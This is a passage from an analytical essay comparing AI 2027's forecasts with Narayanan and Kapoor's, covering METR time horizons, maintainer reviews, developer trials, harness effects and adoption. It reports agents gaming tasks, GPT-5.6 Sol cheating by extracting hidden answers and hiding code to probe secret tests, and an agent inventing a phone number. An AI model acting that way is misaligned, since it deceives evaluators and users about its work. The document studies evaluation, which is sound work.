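| Clear instructions and automatic scoring | Overstates it | Agents do worse when they can't tell whether a solution works |
| Human times from newcomers | Overstates it | A slow human time makes a task count as long |
| No colleagues, few costly mistakes | Overstates it | Real jobs add these difficulties |
| Human times from successful attempts only | Understates it | Tasks that defeat many people look shorter than they are |
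| Strict scoring on some tasks | Understates it | The program may reject work that an employer would accept |
| Limited effort to improve the agents' tools and prompts | Understates it | Better elicitation could raise the scores |

The bias from counting only successful attempts is largest on long tasks, where the human success rate was often below 50%. METR thinks many of these failures happened because its payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on. METR's estimates of task length are therefore least reliable for the long tasks, which matter most for the forecasts.

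Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. They found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which supports METR's basic idea. But doublings of the horizon do not always represent equal progress, which complicates any attempt to measure the gap in doublings.

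### Messier tasks and Jurkovic's lag

Kwa and colleagues at METR also checked whether their simplifications matter. They rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder, such as a scarce resource, a novel situation or the need to coordinate in real time. A task gets one point of "messiness" for each property it has. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

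Among HCAST tasks of similar length, each extra point of messiness lowered AI's success rate by about 8 percentage points. If that relationship continued, an agent that succeeds on 60% of tasks of average messiness would succeed on about 13% of those that score 9, and on none that score 11 or more. But none of METR's tasks is that messy, so we can't tell from its data whether the relationship continues.

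Between January 2023 and May 2025, AI success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the tidier tasks. If current methods could not overcome messiness, progress on the messier tasks should have stalled, but METR found no sign that it had.

Jurkovic used the two groups of tasks to estimate how many months of delay the lack of good feedback might cause. He took the highest success rate any AI had reached on the messier tasks and looked for the date when an AI first exceeded that rate on the tidier ones.

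| Task length | Best result on messier tasks | First AI to exceed it on tidier tasks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | About 60%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | A version of GPT-4, November 2023 | 15 months |
| Over an hour | About 10%, o1, December 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 7 months |

Jurkovic thought the longer tasks were more representative of the work an AI would face at that milestone. Lifland and FutureSearch did not use this method.

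If success rates rise in parallel on both kinds of task, the lag is how long AI takes to become as good at messy tasks as it already is at tidy ones. METR's trends make this a reasonable inference within its own tasks. But both groups are tidy by the standards of real work. A program scores every task in both, so the comparison can't show what happens when nobody can easily score the result. The 16 properties also cover much more than feedback. The 7-month figure depends on a success rate of about 10%, where a few lucky runs could change which model reaches that rate first and move the date by months.

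Jurkovic's final estimate for the feedback gap was 3 months, which is lower than the result of any of his calculations. Besides the two lags, he estimated that letting an agent make several attempts and keep the best was worth 4 to 8 months of progress. He guessed that this was about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months, and that an AI at this stage would already have crossed half of it, which leaves 6 to 12 months. His interval ran from 0.5 to 18 months, partly because he thought training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to others. That gives a median of √(0.5 × 18) = 3 months, which would have been 6 if the lower end had been 2 months. His central estimate is low because he thought the gap might be almost nothing, which the measured lags don't support.

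### FutureSearch's case for a longer delay

FutureSearch estimated the same gap at 18.3 months. Dan Schwarz, one of its forecasters, explained why in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 – not so fast*, and said the group disagreed most with Lifland and Jurkovic about feedback.

Schwarz points out that developers train AI systems with feedback from human raters, from models that imitate those raters, or from automatic tests. For a project that takes a person six months, people might need about that long to produce good examples or check the AI's work. He therefore finds it hard to imagine that developers could build an AI for such projects in much less than six months. FutureSearch's estimate leaves time for about three such rounds of feedback, while the average of Lifland's and Jurkovic's estimates, 4.5 months, is too short for one.

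FutureSearch also pointed to how AI agents got their scores on RE-Bench, where they can check their score at any time. The agents checked about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. A substantial part of the agents' performance came from adjusting the initial settings and seeing whether the score improved, which is of little use on a project that has no score.

The group also added time for other parts of real work. It allowed 8 months more than the average of the other two forecasters for very large codebases, because it thought big changes differ in kind from small ones. It allowed 10 months more than their average for difficulties missing from the list. Schwarz thought the most likely of these was communication, since a team of agents would have to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results.

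Lifland, who reviewed Schwarz's post, had kept his own estimate lower because he expects an AI to learn from huge projects how to cope with poor feedback. If those skills carry over, developers may not need to train it on many complete six-month projects. Checking work can also be much faster than doing it. In METR's repository experiment, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to score a solution, and for every issue, scoring took less time than fixing.

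Those were small fixes, however, and a reviewer can't always tell in a few minutes whether a design will cause trouble six months later. Schwarz's argument is strongest for work whose flaws may not show for months, and weaker for projects that developers can break into parts and check one at a time. Neither side has measured how much of a lab's coding is of each kind.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

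A more direct way to measure the gap is to ask the people responsible for the software whether they would use code that has passed a benchmark's automatic tests. METR first tried this on 18 tasks, with its own staff reviewing one model's work. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four active maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests, or proposed changes to code. AI agents had written them for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each change.

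Maintainers' decisions vary, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, as a baseline. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time. METR therefore divided each AI's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the AI models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, some for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke unrelated code or did not solve the problem. The results were very similar when METR also counted as accepted any change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance.

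METR leaves open whether the models could have done better work. Each agent got one attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a reviewer comments on it. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. But METR made the review easier to pass by asking the maintainers to overlook the absence of tests, which they would normally require.

Automatic tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change and not every possible solution. METR had maintainers review some of the changes that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only 1 of 27 problems. So in METR's sample, overly strict tests did little to offset the ones that were too lenient.

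The models in the study date from mid-2024 to September 2025, and the newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on more problems than its predecessor, but maintainers rejected many of the additional solutions for poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. If that trend continued, maintainers would reject a smaller share of the passing solutions from 2026 models, and the 24-point gap would already be out of date.

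### Developers with and without AI

AI-written code that needs repairs may still save time, or the repairs may take longer than writing the code by hand. METR tested this in a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers between February and June 2025. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use the AI tools of early 2025, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI had sped them up.

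This result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers' reviews make it slightly less surprising. Experienced developers are also more like METR's maintainers than its contractors, so AI had to save time for people who were probably already fast.

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with more developers and newer tools. Developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference. The two estimates match the range of 1.04 to 1.2 that Kokotajlo cites for coding uplift.

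METR (2026) considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. Some tasks also dropped out of the experiment. For example, if half of all developers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save 5%, the true average saving is 22.5%. If three quarters of the first group refuse to join, a trial of the remaining developers will find an average saving of only 12%.

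METR therefore thinks the trial probably underestimates AI's benefits. But a developer's refusal to work without AI doesn't show how much time AI saves, because developers in the first trial believed it was helping even as it slowed them down. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, explores how much selection could affect the results. Its author estimated a 20% speedup by deliberately choosing values that favour AI, and did not present this as a best guess.

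As quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026), METR thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but describes its data as very weak evidence of how much more. The results for returning developers also suggest a larger speedup, though only some of the original group came back. It is therefore fairly clear that the speedup grew, but the trial can't establish whether uplift was 1.2 or 2, a difference that moves Kokotajlo's simple forecast by a year.

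### A job outside the test environment

METR's trials measured how much AI helps a person. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a different kind of test to find out whether an AI agent can complete a whole job. In an open-world evaluation, researchers give an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting. They may step in when something incidental blocks the agent, and they judge the result mainly by studying a record of its actions.

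Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to expect benchmarks to become less informative as AI improves. Researchers have to specify a benchmark task precisely and score it automatically, and those same conditions let a company train a model on similar tasks. Models may then improve faster on benchmarks than on work that nobody can score. Benchmarks can also underestimate AI, for instance when an agent fails a task because a CAPTCHA blocks it.

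The researchers reviewed ten earlier open-world evaluations, some of which bear on Schwarz's argument about feedback. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a C compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler cost about $20,000 to build and could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Claude could keep checking its progress against standard compiler test suites. In March, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed on their own and tried to game the task, but one succeeded with human guidance. Two projects can't establish a rule, but one would expect these results if feedback were the main difficulty.

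Kapoor and colleagues also started a project called CRUX to run such evaluations regularly. Its 17 members expect different things from AI, and Kokotajlo took part in conversations that informed the project. For the first experiment, they asked an agent to create a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They chose an easy app to test everything other than the programming. The agent had to sign the app, write a privacy policy and put it online, fill in Apple's forms, and respond if a reviewer objected.

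The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and used software called OpenClaw to control a Mac. It had its own email, GitHub and Apple developer accounts. After two dry runs without Apple's review process, it built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The whole experiment cost about $1,000, mostly because the agent kept checking whether Apple had replied.

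The researchers counted two errors. First, the agent could no longer find the login details they had given it for the Apple account and asked for help. A team member suggested reusing the earlier details, and the agent then found another stored key that let it continue. This was the only avoidable human intervention. Second, the agent invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one. The team discovered this only later, so nobody corrected it, and Apple approved the app anyway.

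The researchers attribute four other interventions to Apple's requirements or to faults in their own setup, such as a software crash. They also spent eight hours preparing the system. Leaving out these interventions and the preparation makes sense when studying what agents will soon be able to do, as CRUX does. A company that wanted to replace an employee would have to count both, although it would need to do the preparation only once for many apps.

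A single success is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent that completes the whole process only one time in 20 could still succeed on its first try. The agent also spent nearly all of the ten days waiting, so the job was shorter than it looks. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the experiment did not test how the agent would respond to one.

The qualitative judgement also has weaknesses. Researchers can't read the whole record of a long task, which may contain hundreds of millions of tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), so they may miss errors, as they did at first with the phone number. Real-world acceptance is an imperfect standard too. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing and one store screenshot had visible formatting errors. SWE-bench's maintainers would probably have been stricter.

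### The gap in months

One can apply Jurkovic's approach to the maintainers' reviews. In METR's sample of 95 problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 in mid-2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63 in September 2025. The pass rate rose by about 28 percentage points a year, so a gap of 24 points corresponds to about 10 months of progress. METR's trend lines suggest that maintainers' acceptance rises 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. At that slower pace, the gap would take about 16 months to close.

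The contractors' times convert in a similar way. A fivefold difference equals 2.3 doublings of the time horizon, and an eighteenfold difference equals 4.2. At AI 2027's rate of 4.5 months per doubling, these doublings would take between 10 and 19 months.

| Comparison | Newest model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Messier and tidier tasks, under an hour | February 2025 | 15 months |
| Messier and tidier tasks, over an hour | December 2024 | 7 months |
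| Maintainers' reviews and automatic tests | September 2025 | 10 to 16 months |
| Maintainers' and contractors' working times | December 2024 | 10 to 19 months |

These lags overlap, so it would be wrong to add them up. For example, a maintainer who rejects code because it ignores the project's conventions is objecting to a lack of context, which also slowed the contractors. The developer trials and the app experiment don't yield a figure in months.

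Five of the gaps concern how real work differs from a tidy test. Lifland's medians for these add up to about 18 months, Jurkovic's to 11 and FutureSearch's to 48. The measured lags are close to Lifland's and Jurkovic's totals, which gives their estimates some support. But the lags were measured on small tasks, and their gaps begin only after an AI has saturated RE-Bench and can manage month-long projects. FutureSearch's additional months come mostly from difficulties that small tasks don't have, such as checking six months of work or serving dozens of people with conflicting wishes.

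The lag may also be growing. If acceptance by maintainers rises 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, it is improving at only about two thirds of their pace, and the lag grows by about four months every year. That would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that scores will pull further ahead of usefulness. However, the difference in pace is uncertain. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The messier tasks in METR's own suite also showed no such slowdown up to May 2025.

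## How much does a score depend on how the model is run?

Changing how testers run a model, or what they count as a success, can shift its score by as much as a year or two of AI progress would. *AI 2027* forecasts what a lab could get from its best model under favourable conditions, whereas most people use weaker models with the settings the product gives them.

Testers call the software around a model a harness. It shows the model the task, carries out the actions the model chooses, and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use. It may also limit how much the model can do on each task. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, the limit is 50 steps, and leading models had reached it in 51% of their failures. A higher limit would probably have let some of those attempts succeed, but not the ones in which the model was stuck in a loop.

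The scoring rule can reward unwanted behaviour. If a multiple-choice medical exam has no penalty for wrong answers, a model scores highest by answering every question, even when it has to guess. Kapoor and colleagues point out that such guessing does harm when a doctor relies on the answer.

### What AI 2027 allows

Lifland and Jurkovic took their rules for RE-Bench from a forecasting survey. An AI may use any tools, any harness and any number of attempts, as long as it has no systematic advantage over the human testers and costs no more than they would. For example, it may not use the internet if the human testers had to work without it.

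The survey also explains how to calculate the cost of human labor when an AI solves only part of a test. Suppose a test has ten questions, and paying a person to solve them would cost $10 for the easiest, $20 for the next and so on up to $100. An AI solves six. The cheapest six cost $210, and each of the four unsolved questions adds $60, the price of the most expensive of those six. The AI may therefore spend up to $450 on the whole test.

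Lifland and Jurkovic apply a similar limit to time horizons, requiring the AI to finish at least as quickly and cheaply as a person. This made no difference to METR's early results, because METR had spent far less than the limit. They roughly estimated that the AI was about 30 times cheaper than people on the median task and perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper on average. A lab willing to spend as much on AI as on engineers might therefore have got better results than METR. Lifland expected little benefit from exceeding the limit. He guessed that an AI with a 40% success rate within human time and cost would reach only 45% to 50% if it could take ten times as long.

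Lifland and Jurkovic assume that labs' internal models are 1.2 months ahead of public ones, with an 80% interval from about a week to six months. They mention a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing the main phase of its training, while xAI took about a month with Grok 3. The short lead makes sense as long as companies keep releasing models quickly. If a company kept its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does in the scenario, public test results could lag much further behind.

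### Keeping the best of several attempts

On RE-Bench, a model may try a task several times and submit only its best result. Lifland and Jurkovic accept this because the human testers could also see their scores as they worked.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance of at least one good solution, but someone still has to pick it out. The table shows how often the chosen solution is good, depending on how reliable the scorer is. The imperfect scorer accepts every good solution but also half of the bad ones, and the agent submits one of the accepted solutions at random.

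| Attempts | Perfect scorer | Imperfect scorer | No scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 31% | 20% |
| 10 | 89% | 33% | 20% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 33% | 20% |

With the imperfect scorer, two of every three accepted solutions are bad, no matter how many attempts the agent makes. RE-Bench has good scorers because its tasks produce numbers, such as a program's running time or a model's error rate. Making a codebase easier to maintain produces no such number. Automatic tests are often the best substitute, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed such tests.

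The agents also relied on the scorer much more than people did, even though the rules gave both equal access. At the hourly rates FutureSearch cited, an agent would check its score 200 to 300 times in eight hours, and a person 27 times.

Lifland guesses that keeping the best attempt is worth 1 to 18 months of progress, while Jurkovic guesses 4 to 8. The midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale are close, at 4.2 and 5.7 months.

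Repeated attempts also cost money, which matters for the superhuman coder because the lab has to run 30 agents per engineer on 5% of its computing budget. If an agent needed ten attempts for each usable result, the lab would need ten times as much computing power. Prices would take a year to fall enough to offset this at the tenfold annual rate FutureSearch considered, or about seven months at Epoch AI's median rate of fiftyfold a year. Lifland expects an AI that capable to use computing power more efficiently than by making repeated attempts, so the delay could be shorter.

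### One model, two harnesses

A harness can make a much bigger difference than these estimates suggest. In ARC-AGI-3, an AI plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, scored only 7.8%, which puzzled the company because the model had beaten much longer video games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of Sol's low score to memory. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with "compaction", which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about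 a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, later found an even larger effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the Standard harness, in which the model chooses which notes to keep, with a Provider Adapter harness that uses OpenAI's memory features. "Reasoning effort" is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

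| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also cost less at every setting, so too little spending doesn't explain the Standard harness's low scores.

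ARC Prize publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness runs every company's model under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The adapter is closer to how OpenAI runs its models in its own products, so it is the better guide to what OpenAI could do with Astra. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW and others had compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large increase.

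Astra's best score would probably not meet AI 2027's cost rule. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is just under $18 per completed game, so $18,817 would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games, while the public set has 25.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in a harness that let it write and run code. In one maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats this as a test of the model and its tools combined. A lab would naturally let its AI write code, but the comparison with people would arguably be unfair under AI 2027's rules.

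### When the model cheats

The biggest problem in measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was deciding what to count as a success. METR (2026) considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same type of harness. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

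The table shows METR's results for the 50% horizon. The last column converts each difference into months at AI 2027's central rate of 4.5 months per doubling.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Difference in months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 12 |
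| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Over 20 |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR also thinks that the prompts and the wording of a task affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might have got different figures even with the same rule for counting cheating.

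An employer would prefer METR's standard rule, since code that only fools the tests is useless. The higher figures are more useful for predicting what the model could do if its developers stopped it from cheating. An agent that can consult a scorer freely also has more opportunities to cheat. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests.

METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to judge one model, but if METR needs the trend to decide which measurement to believe, forecasters can't use that measurement to check whether the trend has continued.

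### What ordinary users get

Ordinary users get far less out of a model than testers do. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example that under 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on a given day. That figure is for free users only, according to numbers that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in August 2025 (quoted in Willison 2025). Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, it was 7%. If one user in 20 had Plus, the overall share would still have been below 1.3%.

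GPT-5's automatic switching changed this almost at once. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chose a model based on the type and difficulty of the request and whether the user had asked it to think hard. Altman reported that daily use of thinking models had risen to 7% of free users and 24% of Plus users. Users hadn't needed training or a new habit, so much of the earlier gap must have come from the product's design.

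These percentages don't have to reach 100 for people to get full value from the models, because a quick answer is good enough for many questions. A perfect router would send those questions to the fast model.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI removed automatic switching in December 2025 for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* suggests that OpenAI did this partly because reasoning models can take several minutes and most users don't want to wait.

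By August 2026, paying ChatGPT users had one model for both quick replies and long reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026). Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a "Think" button. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* notes that the button makes Luna think longer but doesn't switch to a stronger model. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than the previous free default.

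OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show a similar division in October. Free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna in ordinary chats, and most paying users get GPT-6 Sol. Astra, the model that scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, is available in ChatGPT only through the Pro reasoning option. However, GPT-6 can start answering while it is still thinking, so waiting is less of a problem.

Product design can therefore narrow the gap between testers and users, for example by choosing the model for the user and making waits less of a nuisance. The part of the gap that comes from cost is harder to close. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in 2026, so abilities that were once expensive do become cheap enough to give away. But the best setup at any moment will probably still use more computing power than a company wants to give free users. The typical user may always be behind the best-equipped one, even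 while getting much better AI every year.

Users also have to learn which jobs to give an AI, what information it needs and how to check the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users* cites OpenAI's claim that, six months after joining, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many types of work. This suggests that users learn, although the figures may leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT.

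At the other extreme, OpenAI says that agentic work through Codex, its coding agent, accounts for 99.8% of the text its models produce for its own staff each week. That figure exaggerates the contrast, because an agent that works for hours produces far more text than a short chat, but it shows how differently a lab can use its models.

### The best setup and the typical one

The date of the superhuman coder depends on the best setup a lab can afford to run at scale. The lab can use unreleased models, design a harness for them and employ people who know the models' quirks. Many of its experiments also come with a scorer, so repeated attempts are more useful there than in most offices. A low score in a generic harness is therefore weak evidence against an early date, as Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate. If a high score depended on a perfect scorer, or on spending that the lab couldn't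 repeat across thousands of agents, it is also only weak evidence for an early date.

The effect on the whole economy depends more on what a typical user gets from a typical attempt. Kapoor and colleagues value best-case tests as early warnings, because abilities that appear only under favourable conditions may soon become widespread. They recommend also reporting figures such as the success rate per dollar, to show what to expect on an ordinary attempt. A setup can quickly become cheaper. While waiting for Apple, their App Store agent reorganised its own checks without prompting and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

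If product design and falling prices bring today's best setup to ordinary users within a year or two, elicitation can explain only a small part of the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Reorganising companies and institutions around AI, which is slower, would have to account for most of that time.

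## How fast is AI being adopted, and whose adoption matters?

AI is spreading very quickly when measured by users or revenue, but much more slowly when measured by how many firms use it or how much finished work they get from it. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree about the present as well as the future, and both can cite real figures. Two large 2026 studies of software development found that people write much more code after they start using AI, and that the human work that comes after the coding becomes a bottleneck.

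### What AI 2027 assumes about adoption

The *AI 2027* forecast barely accounts for adoption. Lifland and Jurkovic mention adoption lag as a possible slowdown but never give it a value, and Lifland did not add one when he made seven changes to the model in May 2025.

In effect, the published model assumes that labs adopt AI immediately. In it, the pace of research depends on how far AI has come towards the superhuman coder, so researchers benefit from a new ability as soon as an AI has it. The model would account for slow adoption only if the forecasters included it in their guesses about how much AI helps. Read literally, the AI Futures Project's newer assumption that development goes as fast as is technically feasible also rules out labs being slow to change their habits.

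A lab that is slow to adopt AI would lose little progress at first. If AI makes algorithmic progress 15% faster, a lab that takes six months to start using it loses less than one month of progress. The loss grows as AI becomes more helpful.

### The boldest users

The AI Futures Project also thinks adoption outside the labs is fast. In his reply for the project, Scott Alexander argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative institutions, such as courts and hospitals, even though the most aggressive users determine the pace of adoption. His example is the website X, which released an untested update of its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and produced violent abuse for hours. X briefly took it down, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it came back.

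Alexander's explanation is that language models are general and somewhat like people, so a lawyer can consult a chatbot much as they would a paralegal, often against company policy. He supports this with figures available in 2025, which he says will never be lower.

| Group | Alexander's figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making | How often, and whether it changed their decisions |
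| Legal professionals | AI adoption rose from 19% to 79% in a year | How much of their work involves AI |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help them code, and 14% planned to | How much faster they worked |
| Users of Cursor, an AI code editor | A million a day, producing almost a billion lines of code | How much of the code anyone kept |
| Microsoft | AI wrote 30% of its code | Whether Microsoft produced more software |
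| Government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week | What they used it for |

The first three figures count people who use AI, whether they depend on it all day or ask it an occasional question. The survey of government employees is more informative because it measures how often they use it. Cursor and Microsoft measure how much code AI produces, but code is only useful if it ends up in working software.

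These figures still show that fear of mistakes does not keep professionals away from AI, but they are much weaker evidence that the professions have reorganised their work around it.

### Users, hours and tasks

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion and argue that what people use AI for matters more than how many use it. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which a majority of doctors used AI, but that majority includes doctors who use it to transcribe dictated notes. In 2024, only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

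That is far below Alexander's 76%, but both numbers could be right. "Clinical decision-making" is a broad term, and it might cover asking about a drug interaction, even if the doctor never asks for a diagnosis.

Both sides approve of doctors using AI for second opinions. Alexander, who is a doctor, says he and his colleagues often ask AI to check a treatment plan for red flags. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this sensible because even unreliable AI is very helpful for catching errors. A false alarm takes the doctor a minute to check, and a missed warning leaves the doctor no worse off than before, provided they don't become careless. Letting the AI decide would be much riskier, and malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage it. The popularity of chatbots among doctors is therefore weak evidence of how soon AI will take over their decisions.

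The original essay made a similar argument about working time. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. The corresponding estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of hours, which amounts to assuming that people get about 25% more done in an hour with AI. These figures predate the widespread use of coding agents and are now mainly of historical interest.

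The same research found that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer, which took three years to reach 20% of adults. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the comparison ignores how many hours people spent using each technology and how much a computer cost. Buying an expensive computer is a much bigger commitment than opening a free website.

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than other well-known services. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until a person's friends had joined. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix required a subscription and started with a limited selection. The chart also leaves out Threads and Pokémon Go, which grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, though Threads later proved somewhat disappointing.

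The chart also stops after two months. ChatGPT apparently took about another year to go from 100 million users to 200 million, so its growth fell from around 50 million users a month to around 8 million. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the growth in the first two months mostly reflected curiosity. They are right about the chart, but the slowdown didn't predict later growth well either, since OpenAI has now claimed a billion active users.

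Narayanan and Kapoor also offer an explanation for why AI seems to spread so fast. In the 1990s, people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and many had tried it at work or at a friend's house by the time they bought one. AI companies now release each new capability to everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster, but say it feels dramatically faster. They note that OpenAI now sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere use AI, which suggests that access alone is not enough.

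### Is time or money a better measure?

Counting hours of use can understate a technology's effect. Alexander points out that Amazon has transformed shopping even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. Counting only hours at work also misses much of what people do with chatbots. A reader of AI as Normal Technology quoted OpenAI's finding that about 70% of consumer use of ChatGPT is unrelated to work.

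Agents make time spent using AI a worse measure of adoption. If an engineer spends ten minutes giving instructions to an agent that then works for five hours, a survey of working time records only the ten minutes. As agents improve, people could spend less time using AI while it does more of their work.

Alexander suggests looking at how much people are willing to pay. Another commenter, who appears to write for Epoch AI, agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about the chart but thought they were probably underestimating diffusion, because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than almost any other company's. The commenter cautioned that revenue is an imperfect measure, since some subscribers may hardly use what they pay for. Revenue from developers who pay by the token also rises when models produce longer answers to the same question, though falling prices lower it.

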